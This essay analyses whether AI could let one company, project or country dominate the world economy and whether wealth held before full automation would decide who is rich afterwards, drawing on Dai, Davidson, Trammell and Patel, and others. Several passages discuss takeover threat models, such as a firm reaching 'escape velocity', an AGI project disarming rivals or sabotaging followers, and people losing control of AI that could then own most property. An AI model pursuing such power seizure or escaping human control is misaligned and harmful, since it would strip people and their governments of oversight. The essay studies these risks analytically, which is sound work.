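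Companies get harder to manage as they grow. Ten people form 45 possible pairs, while a hundred form 4,950, so there are far more opportunities for misunderstanding. Executives can focus on only a few problems at once, and they rely on reports that lose information on the way up. If each level of management passes on 90 percent of what matters, a chief executive seven levels up hears less than half of it. Employees also have their own aims, so the company must spend money checking their work.

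Suppose that each employee adds $100,000 a year before coordination costs, and that those costs rise with the square of the number of employees:

net gain = $100,000 × employees − k × employees²

If k is $1, the best size for a company is 50,000 employees, because beyond that each new employee adds more to coordination costs than to output. If AI cuts k to 1 cent, the best size rises to 5 million. For it to reach 3.6 billion, roughly the world's workforce, k would have to fall from $1 to almost nothing, a factor of 72,000. AI could therefore make companies a hundred times larger without making a single company the most efficient way to run the world economy.

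### What changes if the workers are copies of one AI

Wei Dai, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, thinks most of these costs could disappear (*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, 2019). He imagines a company whose workers are all AIs that try to do what the chief executive wants. Human colleagues often hide information from each other because they want different things. Copies of one AI would have the same goals, so they could ask each other for information and trust the answers. The company wouldn't need to monitor them or design bonuses to keep them honest.

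Dai also argues that monopolies in different industries would gain by merging. Suppose one company has a monopoly on an AI service, and another has a monopoly on a machine that needs one unit of the service. Neither has any production costs, and customers buy 100 − P machines at a price of P. If the companies are separate, the first earns the most by charging 50, and the second then charges 75 for the machine and sells 25. Their combined profit is 1,875. If they merge, the service costs the machine division nothing, and the company earns the most by charging 50 for the machine. It sells 50 and makes 2,500. Customers also gain, because the machine is cheaper.

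Companies can already merge to get this benefit, but a human conglomerate loses much of it to poor coordination. If AI removed that loss, governments might have less economic reason to limit the size of companies. Dai concedes that voters who fear concentrated power could still insist on such limits.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling but doubted that it would apply to companies, because laws already stop them from gaining too much power. He also pointed out that shared goals don't remove every difficulty of coordination. In his experience, large companies struggled to coordinate because their plans were too big and complicated to understand. Dai replied that a conglomerate could let its divisions operate like separate companies and step in only where coordination brought a clear gain. Shah then worried that each division might become a monopoly, leaving the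 conglomerate with no competitor to compare it with.

Dai admits that theory has misled people about this before. Many intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and for a while the Soviet economy seemed to support that view.

Under Coase's theory, AI might also make companies smaller. If AI agents can find a supplier, negotiate a contract and check the delivery within seconds, buying from other companies becomes cheaper too. Companies grow only if AI lowers the cost of managing work by more than it lowers the cost of trading. A comment on *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* suggests that it might, since AIs from the same developer could probably coordinate better than AIs from different developers. Nobody has yet measured that difference.

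Copies of one AI also share its flaws. Suppose each of ten AI models has a 1 percent chance of a hidden fault that would stop the factories it runs. If ten companies use ten unrelated models, their factories will almost certainly not all stop at once. If one conglomerate uses the same model everywhere, there is a 1 percent chance that all its factories stop.

Even if a single giant company would be the most efficient, that doesn't determine which one it would be. If several companies have equally good AI, each could offer to run everything, and none has to let another absorb it. Under Dai's argument, an early leader therefore has an advantage only if its AI is much better than anyone else's, or if it has the money to buy the others.

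### If AI manages every investment

A 2026 forum essay, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, argues that one conglomerate could take over the economy even if everybody gets powerful AI at once. In its scenario, everyone tells the same AI to maximize returns. Some agents find better opportunities early, mostly by luck, and use the profits to enter the next-best markets. Because an agent can copy itself, it never has too many businesses to manage. The fastest-growing fund keeps outbidding the others or merging with them until it owns everything worth owning.

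To dominate the economy, a company has to grow faster than the others. If two funds both grow at 30 percent a year, their relative sizes never change. If one grows at 30 percent and an equally large one at 20, the faster fund needs about 57 years to own 99 percent of their combined wealth. The company's advantage therefore has to last, but if all companies have identical AI, an early advantage from luck should not reliably recur. The essay later drops the assumption of identical AI and says that the leading laboratories will get powerful AI first, which makes their advantage easier to explain.

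The assumption that size never hurts returns is more doubtful. Copying an agent removes the shortage of attention, but it doesn't create more good investments. Suppose the world has $100 billion of opportunities that return 30 percent, and everything else returns 10 percent. A $10 billion fund could invest entirely in the good opportunities and earn 30 percent, but a $1 trillion fund could invest at most a tenth of its money in them and would earn at most 12 percent. Smaller funds could therefore grow faster.

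The essay also says that market leaders would set prices just low enough to keep newcomers out. If newcomers have equally good AI and can raise money, that price might be close to cost, and most of the benefit would go to customers. Leaders could charge much more in markets like chip manufacturing, where a newcomer needs years to build a factory.

Competition law hardly appears in the argument, although the conglomerate grows partly by mergers that authorities could block. A reply to the essay says that a large enough fortune would overcome such obstacles, because its owners could influence the law, charge monopoly prices or eventually use force. That is possible, but the conglomerate would need this power before it became too large to stop.

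### Growing to the size of the world economy

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. World output is roughly $120 trillion, about 1,765 times as much, so Anthropic's revenue would have to double almost eleven times to match it. The time this takes is

quarters needed = log(1,765) ÷ log(1 + growth per quarter)

If Anthropic kept growing at 47 percent a quarter, its rate in the third quarter, it would take about 19 quarters, or five years. At its second-quarter rate of 144 percent, it would take about two years. Whether growth slows matters even more than which of these rates is used.

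| Growth after the third quarter of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| 144 percent every quarter | Revenue matches world output in about 2 years |
| 47 percent every quarter | Revenue matches world output in about 5 years |
| The rate falls by a tenth each quarter, from 47 percent to 42, then 38 and so on | Revenue levels off at about $3.1 trillion a year |
| The rate falls by two thirds each quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters | Revenue levels off at about $85 billion a year |

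Revenue of $3.1 trillion would be several times what any company earns today, but less than 3 percent of world output. No one can tell from the recent figures which row is right. The *Escape Velocity* post reports that Amodei expects revenue on the scale of a trillion dollars, possibly within one or two years. Anthropic would get there in about seven quarters if it kept growing at 47 percent a quarter. 瓦砾村夫 forecasts nearly $200 billion for 2028, which would take growth of only about 15 percent a quarter.

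GDP counts value added, which is what a company sells minus what it buys from other companies, so revenue also overstates a company's share of world output. If Anthropic bought all its computing from others, that alone would have cost it nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, by Epoch AI's estimate. At most about $7 billion of its $17 billion in revenue would then be value added. Starting from that figure adds only about half a year to the five-year calculation. The bigger obstacle is that to produce most of the world's value added, a company would have to take over its suppliers' work as well as its customers'.

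Customers must also be able to pay. Suppose wages make up half of world output, or $60 trillion, and one AI company replaces every worker, charging half of each worker's wage. Its revenue would be $30 trillion, a quarter of world output. Employers would save the other $30 trillion, but former workers would have much less to spend on what those employers sell. Sales could fall unless company owners spent more or governments gave people money. If a second company offered equally good AI, competition could push the price far below half the wage.

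### Reaching escape velocity

A company could dominate the economy without producing everything in it, if it became too strong for others to stop. The *Escape Velocity* post calls this threshold "escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to leave Earth without falling back. A company reaches it if its power becomes self-sustaining before its rivals recognise the threat, agree on a response and act.

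Suppose a company has 2 units of power and everyone else has 100 between them. The company needs about 5.6 doublings to match them, which takes 17 months if its power doubles every three months and 34 months if it doubles every six. Rivals who need two years to organise would be too late in the first case and in time in the second. Power is harder to measure than this example suggests, because a company can't use a billion dollars of revenue to resist a court order the way an army can resist another army.

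The post supports the model with examples of conquerors who succeeded while they moved faster than their enemies could coordinate, and failed when they slowed down. The histories fit this pattern less neatly. Napoleon defeated three coalitions between 1805 and 1809, so his enemies had already combined against him several times. They beat him after he lost most of his army in Russia. Germany created much of the coalition against it by invading the Soviet Union and declaring war on the United States. Genghis Khan's empire kept expanding for decades after his death, then split mainly because his descendants fought one another.

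Some conquerors did succeed, such as the Chinese state of Qin, which conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC. The rivals had time to combine and had often formed alliances against Qin in the previous century, but these broke down when members saw a chance to do better alone. An alliance of AI companies against the leading one could fail in the same way if a member left in return for a valuable contract from the leader.

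The East India Company is the closest comparison, since it was a private company that ruled much of India and had an army about twice the size of Britain's. The British government, rather than a coalition of rivals, brought it down by regulating it more and more closely from 1773 and taking over its territories in 1858, after a rebellion. This suggests that a company's own government may be a greater danger to it than its competitors. But the takeover came 93 years after the company gained control of Bengal's taxes, which would be far too slow for the kind of AI growth the post describes.

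The post describes early signs of resistance, including a price war started by Meta and cooperation among large companies in favour of open-weight models. It also cites Anthropic's success in its disputes with the American government as a sign that the company may be unusually hard to restrain. This evidence is now weaker, because the appeals court ruled against Anthropic in September, after the post was written.

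### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a more extreme outcome in *AGI and World Government* (2026). In this scenario, the first project to build AGI becomes a world government without anyone planning it.

The argument assumes that developers can make AI reliably do what they want. An AI project's board would then decide which goals and rules to give its AI. If the AI improved itself very quickly, in an "intelligence explosion", the project could soon have AI far more capable than anyone else's. The project might then automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed, or stop competitors from building similar systems. After that, it could choose whether to share power. Forethought calls this speculative. It says the project's advantage would depend on how fast and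 how long the AI kept improving, and whether the project needed outsiders' help.

Forethought argues that a private company is the least likely kind of project to come to dominate the whole economy. The company's government starts with far more force, can monitor what the company is doing, and can take control of it when the danger becomes clear. A government project would have no such authority above it, though other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for chip-making. An international project would be even harder to restrain, since it could include the countries that make those parts.

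If a company did succeed, its chief executive might be able to ignore the board and become a dictator. Even if the board kept control, the company's largest shareholders would have political power that nobody had voted to give them. Forethought sees this risk as a reason to prefer a project led by several democratic governments, under temporary rules that they would later renegotiate. It doesn't claim that the risk outweighs every other consideration.

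### How one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether the leader in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone. Today a country can't simply use more output to make more workers. With AGI and robots it could, and the extra workers would produce still more output. Davidson thinks growth could then speed up as an economy gets larger, though he notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. His illustration uses the formula

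size after t years = starting size ÷ (1 − k × starting size × t)

Under this formula, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 0.02, an economy of size 2 grows at 4 percent a year at first, and one of size 1 at 2 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 73% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 24 | 50.0 | 1.9 | 96% |

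The formula can't hold for long, because it makes the larger economy infinite in year 25. But it shows how a moderate advantage could become overwhelming without a war. If both economies grew at the same constant rate, the larger one's share would stay at 67 percent.

Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade with one another and grow as a single, larger bloc. So a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow everyone else. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. America's share is already too large to rise eightfold, but Davidson thinks a comparable change could bring it to about 70 percent. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

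No country makes everything it needs. If the leading country cut off trade, it would have to recreate work that companies such as ASML have spent decades learning to do. Davidson doesn't consider this decisive, because a country with more than half of world output could withdraw from trade gradually, or use its position to demand trade terms that let it keep growing faster than others.

Davidson takes copying more seriously. Followers can buy and take apart the leader's products, train their own AI on answers from the leader's AI, or steal its designs. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories are. Workers in Germany might use American AI to learn how to build advanced robots, but the robots would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort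 to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that competing American companies would cooperate in such an effort, which would make them poorer in the short run.

A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took most of the solar system's resources would have vastly more than everyone else. It is unclear whether a country could take a share of those resources much larger than its share of world output, because other countries would have strong reasons to stop it.

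### Whether a six-month lead is enough

Davidson thinks a single company could also outgrow the rest of the world, but considers this unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It would then need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before another company caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, which is more than anyone could buy, so the company would have to build factories and robots that build more factories and robots.

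He generously supposes that the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months left. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion at the end. In general,

longest doubling time that works = time before a rival catches up ÷ 8.6

because it takes about 8.6 doublings to go from $1 trillion to $400 trillion. With six months, the capital would have to double every three weeks. With two years, it would have to double about every 2.8 months. Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AGI is a doubling time of about a year, which would require a monopoly lasting more than eight years. He later added that fast doubling seemed more plausible to him if the company's AI had already been through an intelligence explosion by then.

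People who think a six-month lead could let one company dominate the economy expect its AI to improve enormously in that time. If technology advanced a hundred times faster, six months would bring 50 years of progress at the old pace. A company 50 years ahead might invent manufacturing methods that make today's factories irrelevant. It could sell drugs, software and entertainment to pay for raw materials, and keep its best AI and robots for itself.

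Sceptics reply that AI progress may slow while factories still take years to build. A follower that gets equally good AI six months later could then catch up in robots and factories. Companies with essential equipment could also refuse to sell it cheaply. ASML, for example, might wait six months and work with the follower instead. The leader would lose much of its advantage if it tried to replace ASML. It could hire away ASML's suppliers, but what those suppliers made over past years is already in the factories the leader needs.

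Suppose the leading AI company would make $100 billion from getting ASML's machines six months early. ASML could ask for a large part of that, since the leader gets none of it without a deal. The leader would have more bargaining power if it could keep every follower from catching up, for example by sabotage, because ASML would then have no other buyer to wait for. So the disagreement about six months is partly about whether the lead would end by then.

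I suspect no calculation can settle this, since nobody has built a factory that copies itself in a month.

### Suppliers, customers and the state

Anthropic is far from being able to dictate terms. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company has to pay for computing for years, while its customers can leave at any time. Even a company with far better AI would depend on others for chips, electricity and land until it could make or buy its own. Amodei's argument about concentration also implies that owners of computing power, including hardware suppliers, would share in the gains.

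In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, one of the best AI models. According to Kahn, Britain's government then began studying how much losing access to American AI would hurt it. The restriction cut Anthropic off from foreign customers and gave other countries a reason to support alternatives.

A government could instead join with a leading company. Around the end of June, OpenAI reportedly offered the American government a stake in itself, while Anthropic had not discussed one (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). Baker has said that, a few months before the podcast, he considered nationalisation the main risk to Anthropic. If a government took over the leading company, the company's AI could still dominate the economy, but officials might gain more than the founders.

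Governments might act too late to use their greater force, or they might lose the will to act. 80,000 Hours warns that governments now have an incentive to keep citizens healthy and productive because they depend on them for tax revenue, but that this incentive would disappear if AI companies paid most of the taxes. A government in that position might protect its largest taxpayer.

These dangers are greatest if a single company is far ahead. If it has one or two close rivals, governments, suppliers and customers can threaten one company and do business with another, as the Pentagon did when it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Several companies could still take a large part of the world's income between them.

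### How fast institutions can change

Every scenario of rapid dominance depends on better AI quickly leading to more production and more power. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that it will, although they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the pace of technical progress will.

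Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may make it much faster to discover drugs, but companies still have to test them on people, which takes years. If a drug takes four years to discover and six to test, making discovery instant would make the whole process only about 1.7 times as fast. To do much better, people would have to change how they test drugs. Kapoor and colleagues treat this as something to work on, and ask whether computer simulations or different regulatory procedures could shorten the trials.

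*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which both transformed the economy gradually. Factories, for instance, had to change their layout and working methods to get the full benefit of electric motors.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended work. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, because that finding applied to well-specified tasks. If running a company is mostly open-ended work, a large lead on benchmarks might not let one developer manage hundreds of industries. But the tests covered only the models available at the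 time, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat them as models improve.

An AI company could avoid some of these delays by starting new businesses instead of selling AI to old ones. A new insurer run by AI wouldn't have to persuade thousands of employees to change how they work, but it would still need a licence, customers who trusted it and courts that enforced its contracts. A new drug company would still have to run trials. The leading AI company could move much faster in software or advertising than in medicine or electricity. While it waited for permits in the slower industries, its rivals would have time to catch up.

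## Whether wealth held before full automation decides who is rich after it

People who are rich before full automation could stay rich even if no AI company dominates the economy, but it is less clear whether they would keep their lead over everyone else.

### Why money might buy more than it does now

Rudolf Laine argued in December 2024 that AI able to replace human labour would make money far more powerful. At present, rich people find it surprisingly hard to turn money into results, because results depend on talented people. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Laine says that it had much better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX left it far behind. (One reader replied that SpaceX never had less money than Blue Origin, which would weaken the example.)

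A rich person who isn't an expert can't easily tell who is talented. The most talented people are rare, and many care more about their own projects than about a higher salary. Someone hiring AI would have none of these problems. Once an AI had made a research breakthrough, anyone who could pay for the computing power could run a thousand copies of that AI. Talent is still scarce, so Laine's account fits the failure of Google and Meta to push aside poorer AI developers.

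People without money would also lose their main ways of gaining power. Investors now need founders, so a founder with a good idea can become rich. If AI could run a start-up, a venture capital fund could launch hundreds of companies without founders. Laine expects scientists and intellectuals to lose influence in much the same way. Politics might change least, since most people probably want human politicians.

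Many readers took the essay as a warning about inequality between people, so Laine added a note explaining that he mainly fears people in general will lose their leverage. A state that depends on skilled workers has good reasons to educate them and give them some freedom, and they can strike if it doesn't. A state whose economy and army run on AI could ignore a strike.

Poverty isn't Laine's main worry either. He calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, 1 percent of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. People could be that comfortable and still have no say in how the world was run, whether the owners of AI were today's billionaires or people who are now unknown.

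### What determines capital's share of income

Existing fortunes matter more if most income goes to the owners of capital. Economists often model the division of income with this production function:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight capital has, and r sets how easily capital and labour can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If capital and labour each earn what one more unit of them would add to output, then

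capital share = aK^r ÷ (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)

When r is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and K^r shrinks as capital grows, so the capital share falls. When r is between 0 and 1, the elasticity is above 1 and the share rises.

The table adds output and wages to the earlier example of doubling capital per worker. Before the doubling, the economy produces 300 a year, of which owners receive 100 and workers 200.

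| Elasticity | Output | Owners' income | Wages | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 360 | 72 | 288 | 20% |
| 1 | 378 | 126 | 252 | 33% |
| 2 | 389 | 161 | 228 | 41% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, owners have twice as much capital but earn less in total than before. Trammell and his co-author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compare them to people who own the only oases in a desert. Any one of them can earn more by digging another well, but if they all dig, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

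Wages rise in all three rows, even where workers' share of income falls. If capital doubled ten times, owners would receive 94 percent of income with an elasticity of 2 and about 0.05 percent with an elasticity of 0.5.

### Why Piketty could be wrong about the past and right about the future

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. His argument holds only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1. If it is below 1, owners' share of income falls as the rich accumulate more capital.

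Trammell and Patel argued in December 2025 that Piketty was wrong about the past because capital did not easily replace labour. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence of this in the United States. They also point out that inventors mostly try to save labour. If a hundred workers and a thousand robots were interchangeable, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better, and inventors would concentrate on the robots. The capital share has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries, although it recently reached 44 percent in American businesses outside farming.

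Full automation would change this, because robots would no longer need people to operate them. Robots would stay useful as their number grew, and their owners' share of income would approach 100 percent. Piketty's account would then be right, even though it was wrong about past centuries.

To show how unequal incomes could become, Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mixture of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75.

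Trammell and Patel expect the Gini coefficient for income to rise because the rich own more of the assets that would gain from automation. The wealthiest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the poorest half own 1 percent. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the coefficient might settle at a level such as 0.95, which Trammell and Patel give as an example. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

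The rich can also buy assets that others can't. The share of American corporate capital in private companies rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute the trend mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value and that companies can't describe publicly without helping their competitors.

If production no longer needed workers, poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up. They have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, because modern equipment and methods made their workers much more productive. Without the need for workers, a country's income per person would depend mainly on how much capital it had at the start. A few countries could still catch up by selling natural resources, but resources account for only about 5 percent of the world's income.

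### How small differences in growth add up

Suppose two families each have $10 million and earn 10 percent a year. One spends 3 percent of its wealth each year and the other spends 5 percent, so the first family's fortune grows two percentage points faster. With continuous growth,

wealth ratio after t years = starting ratio × e^(gap × t)

where the gap is the difference between the two growth rates, here 0.02. The ratio doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.02, or about 35 years. After a century, the more frugal family is more than seven times as rich as the other. A gap of two points could equally come from better investments.

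Paul Christiano made a similar argument earlier, starting from a simple model in which whoever controls resources also controls what they produce. In this model, people who reinvest everything keep or increase their share of the world's wealth, while people who spend lose share, until the most patient investors own nearly everything. He said the model doesn't fit history because the most valuable resource has always been people, and nobody can own the next generation. People can own machines, so he thought AI might bring the world much closer to the model. He considered this plausible but far from certain.

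A patient small investor could in principle overtake a rich one who spends more. Someone who starts with a thousandth of another person's fortune, and whose wealth grows two percentage points a year faster, would need about 345 years to catch up. If higher returns widened the difference in growth rates to 20 points, it would take about 35 years.

How much risk people take could also change the ranking. If an investment is equally likely each year to gain 60 percent or lose 40 percent, it gains 10 percent on average, but someone who puts everything into it loses 4 percent over one good year and one bad year, because 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. Someone who keeps half in cash, and restores that balance each year, gains 4 percent over the same two years, because 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. Among equally patient people, those who take roughly the right amount of risk would end up with almost all the wealth after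 many years. Trammell and Patel therefore expect future wealth to belong to people who start rich, save nearly everything, choose their risks well and stop their heirs from spending the money.

### Whether owners would receive all the income

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that the capital share could rise a long way without reaching 100 percent. He describes two ways workers' share could fall to zero. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, leaving people without even a comparative advantage in anything. That requires an infinite elasticity, a much stronger condition than an elasticity above 1. Without perfect substitution, capital would have to keep growing without limit until wages were tiny by comparison.

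Capital grows only while an additional machine earns enough to make saving worthwhile:

required return = depreciation + what savers want for waiting

Savers might require a return of 3 to 5 percent on their capital. If the return falls below what they require, they stop adding capital, and capital's share of income stops rising.

Suppose that capital is worth three years of output and earns a third of all income, so that it returns about 11 percent a year before depreciation. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2, this return falls as capital grows, but never below about 3.7 percent. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year and savers want 3 percent after depreciation, they stop adding to it when the return before depreciation reaches 8 percent. By then the amount of capital has roughly tripled, and its share of income has risen from 33 to 46 percent.

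Albrecht calls an outcome of this kind a transition scenario. He thinks the capital share might reach 50, 60 or 70 percent and then level off. This scenario lies between the historical pattern, in which the share stays near 30 to 40 percent, and the scenario Trammell and Patel describe. He says that they go straight to their scenario without considering the transition one, in which the economy could spend decades even if workers' share eventually fell to zero.

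Rapid progress in AI makes it easier to replace workers, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete. Albrecht thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value each year. If savers want another 3 percent, capital has to return 33 percent a year forever, however much of it already exists. A shortage of land or energy could eventually make that impossible.

A return of 33 percent means that capital produces its own value about every three years. Capital in today's economy returns far less. A robot factory that could build a copy of itself within a year would return about 100 percent, well above 33 percent, at least until it ran short of some input. Obsolescence also hurts savers less than the 33 percent figure suggests, because when they replace an old chip they get a much better one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast machines will be able to reproduce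 themselves, and for how long.

Whether capital's share of income ends at 80 or 100 percent matters less for existing fortunes. Wages now make up about 60 percent of income. If they fell to 20 percent, some people could still build wealth from nothing by saving, but far fewer than today.

### Whether people would still pay for human work

Wages could also survive if customers wanted a person to do the work. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind described an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. They valued a unique print by a human artist far more than a unique print by AI. When there were 500 copies, the human artist's print lost much of its value and the AI print lost none. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. He expects similar demand in ordinary jobs, for example for a doctor who delivers a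 diagnosis and offers support after AI has done the rest. But he says economists don't have the data to tell how large that demand will be.

Even a weak preference for human work could keep wages high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell supposes that a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human-made ones. The first machine-made goods add about ten times as much satisfaction as the first human-made ones, but people can have enough of both. Robots can keep increasing K, while the number of people limits L. If L stays at 1, human-made goods receive 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when it is 5, and 99 percent when it is 10. Machine-made goods become so plentiful that hardly anyone will pay for more of them.

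Trammell doubts that this will happen, because machines will keep producing new things for people to want. In the interview, he imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia predicting that people will one day have all the horses and yoghurt they need and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found thousands of other things to buy. Human performances also take up time that customers could spend on better entertainment from machines. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of American GDP, and about half of that goes to wages.

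Existing wealth could still dominate even if some wages survived. Trammell thinks influence would be about as concentrated as it would be without wages if workers' share of income settled below 5 percent, or if most wages went to a few star performers.

### Whether savings would carry over

These calculations all assume that people still own their property after full automation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he thinks several unstated assumptions are unlikely to hold. People would have to keep control of AI far more capable than themselves and continue to own most capital. States would have to respect property claims of any size, including claims to whole galaxies. Mowshowitz expects that if AIs could own property, they would earn better returns than people and eventually hold nearly everything. If they couldn't,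 he thinks they would find it very hard to do business. He also finds it strange that an essay calling for heavy taxes on wealth assumes property rights will last.

Ben Thompson has similar doubts in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but still obeys human owners under the property laws of 2025. To him, it seems more realistic that people would lose control of it. If they kept control, he expects abundance would change their ideas about property, and he asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone had every material thing they wanted.

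These objections are strongest against predictions about the distant future. Over ten or twenty years, courts might keep enforcing existing claims because nobody had agreed on a replacement. If property rights did collapse, people would still be unequal. Whoever controlled the most powerful AI would probably decide who got what, so political power would matter more than savings.

One reply to Laine's essay argues that savings from before advanced AI may keep only part of their value afterwards. Governments might replace markets with central planning, or a war over AI might destroy much of what people own. The people in charge of the leading AI project might also reward their supporters, so one of their friends could end up richer than a billionaire who had opposed them. The reply adds that extra money may do little for its owner in a very rich world, since someone with a whole planet can't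 live much better than someone with half of one.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives eight reasons why today's distribution of wealth might not last. He considers government action fairly likely. Voters may tolerate billionaires while the economy needs entrepreneurs, but be less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats". Large families may also divide up the fortunes, as they often did in the past. If a rich person has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth. Alexander doubts this will matter much, because some of the rich will keep their fortunes whole.

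He also describes how people with no savings could become rich. Suppose the government pays everyone $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year of the transition. Someone who invests half of the first payment would have $25 million a year later. People born after returns had fallen would never get that chance, so the largest gap might be between generations.

A small group might still capture nearly everything. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten, January 2026), Scott Alexander calls this a narrow range of outcomes between human extinction and abundance for all. He thinks most people would be well off even then, because some of the winners would be generous, and mentions that Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth. Such a pledge would help only if someone who had made one was among the winners and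 kept it.

### Keeping assets and keeping rank

A person can keep everything they own and still become much poorer relative to others. Suppose four people each have $500,000 in different assets, and total wealth grows by 30 percent a year for ten years, to about 14 times its starting level. The growth rates in the table are invented.

| Asset | Value after ten years | Owner's share of total wealth |
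|---|---|---|
| A house that gains 2 percent a year | $0.6 million | falls by 91% |
| A bond that pays 5 percent a year | $0.8 million | falls by 88% |
| An index fund that grows with total wealth | $6.9 million | stays the same |
| Shares in an AI laboratory | $50 million if they rise a hundredfold, nothing if the laboratory fails | rises about sevenfold, or falls to zero |

Houses are the main asset of many people who own little else, and real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is an especially poor fit for full automation, because it doesn't help to make computers, robots or energy, and the very rich won't want it. Much of a city house's value also comes from being near other people, which might be worth less if nobody commuted to work.

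Land without a house on it could do better. Alexander expects land on Earth to become very valuable if people spread through space, since nobody can make more of it. For now, someone could buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana for the price of a typical American house.

A bond pays a fixed sum however large the economy becomes, so Alexander prefers shares to bonds. He recommends index funds, which own a small part of many companies, because picking the winners is hard. IBM didn't capture most of the gains from computing, nor did Yahoo from the internet. Even Nvidia might lose its advantage, since it mainly designs chips and AI could learn to do that. But an index fund usually holds only public companies. If most of the growth happened in private ones, the fund's owners would fall behind the people who could invest in them.

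Shares in a successful AI laboratory could make their owners far richer than most of today's billionaires. In that case, an early position in AI would have decided who gained, and many older fortunes would be smaller by comparison. If the profits went instead to the owners of land and power plants, some people with older fortunes might do better than the laboratories' founders.

### How redistribution could change who controls capital

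Trammell and Patel think a global progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. If the largest fortunes would otherwise grow two percentage points faster than the rest, taxing them an extra 2 percent each year would keep the ratio between the two roughly constant.

A single country would struggle to raise taxes on capital because investors can put their money elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, it takes almost a decade for the investor to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At 100 percent a year, it takes less than a year. Robot factories would also be easier to relocate than today's factories, since they wouldn't need a skilled workforce nearby.

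Albrecht objects that workers would bear much of the cost, even if every country agreed. If savers insist on earning 3 percent after tax, a 40 percent tax on capital income means capital must earn 5 percent before tax. People stop building machines that earn less than that, so workers have fewer machines to work with and earn lower wages. This is a serious objection while most people still live on wages, but it has less force under full automation, when there would be few wages left to lose, though the tax would still slow growth. The government could also pass the revenue on to workers. Mowshowitz thinks the economy would be so rich that a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable, provided people still controlled a government able to collect it.

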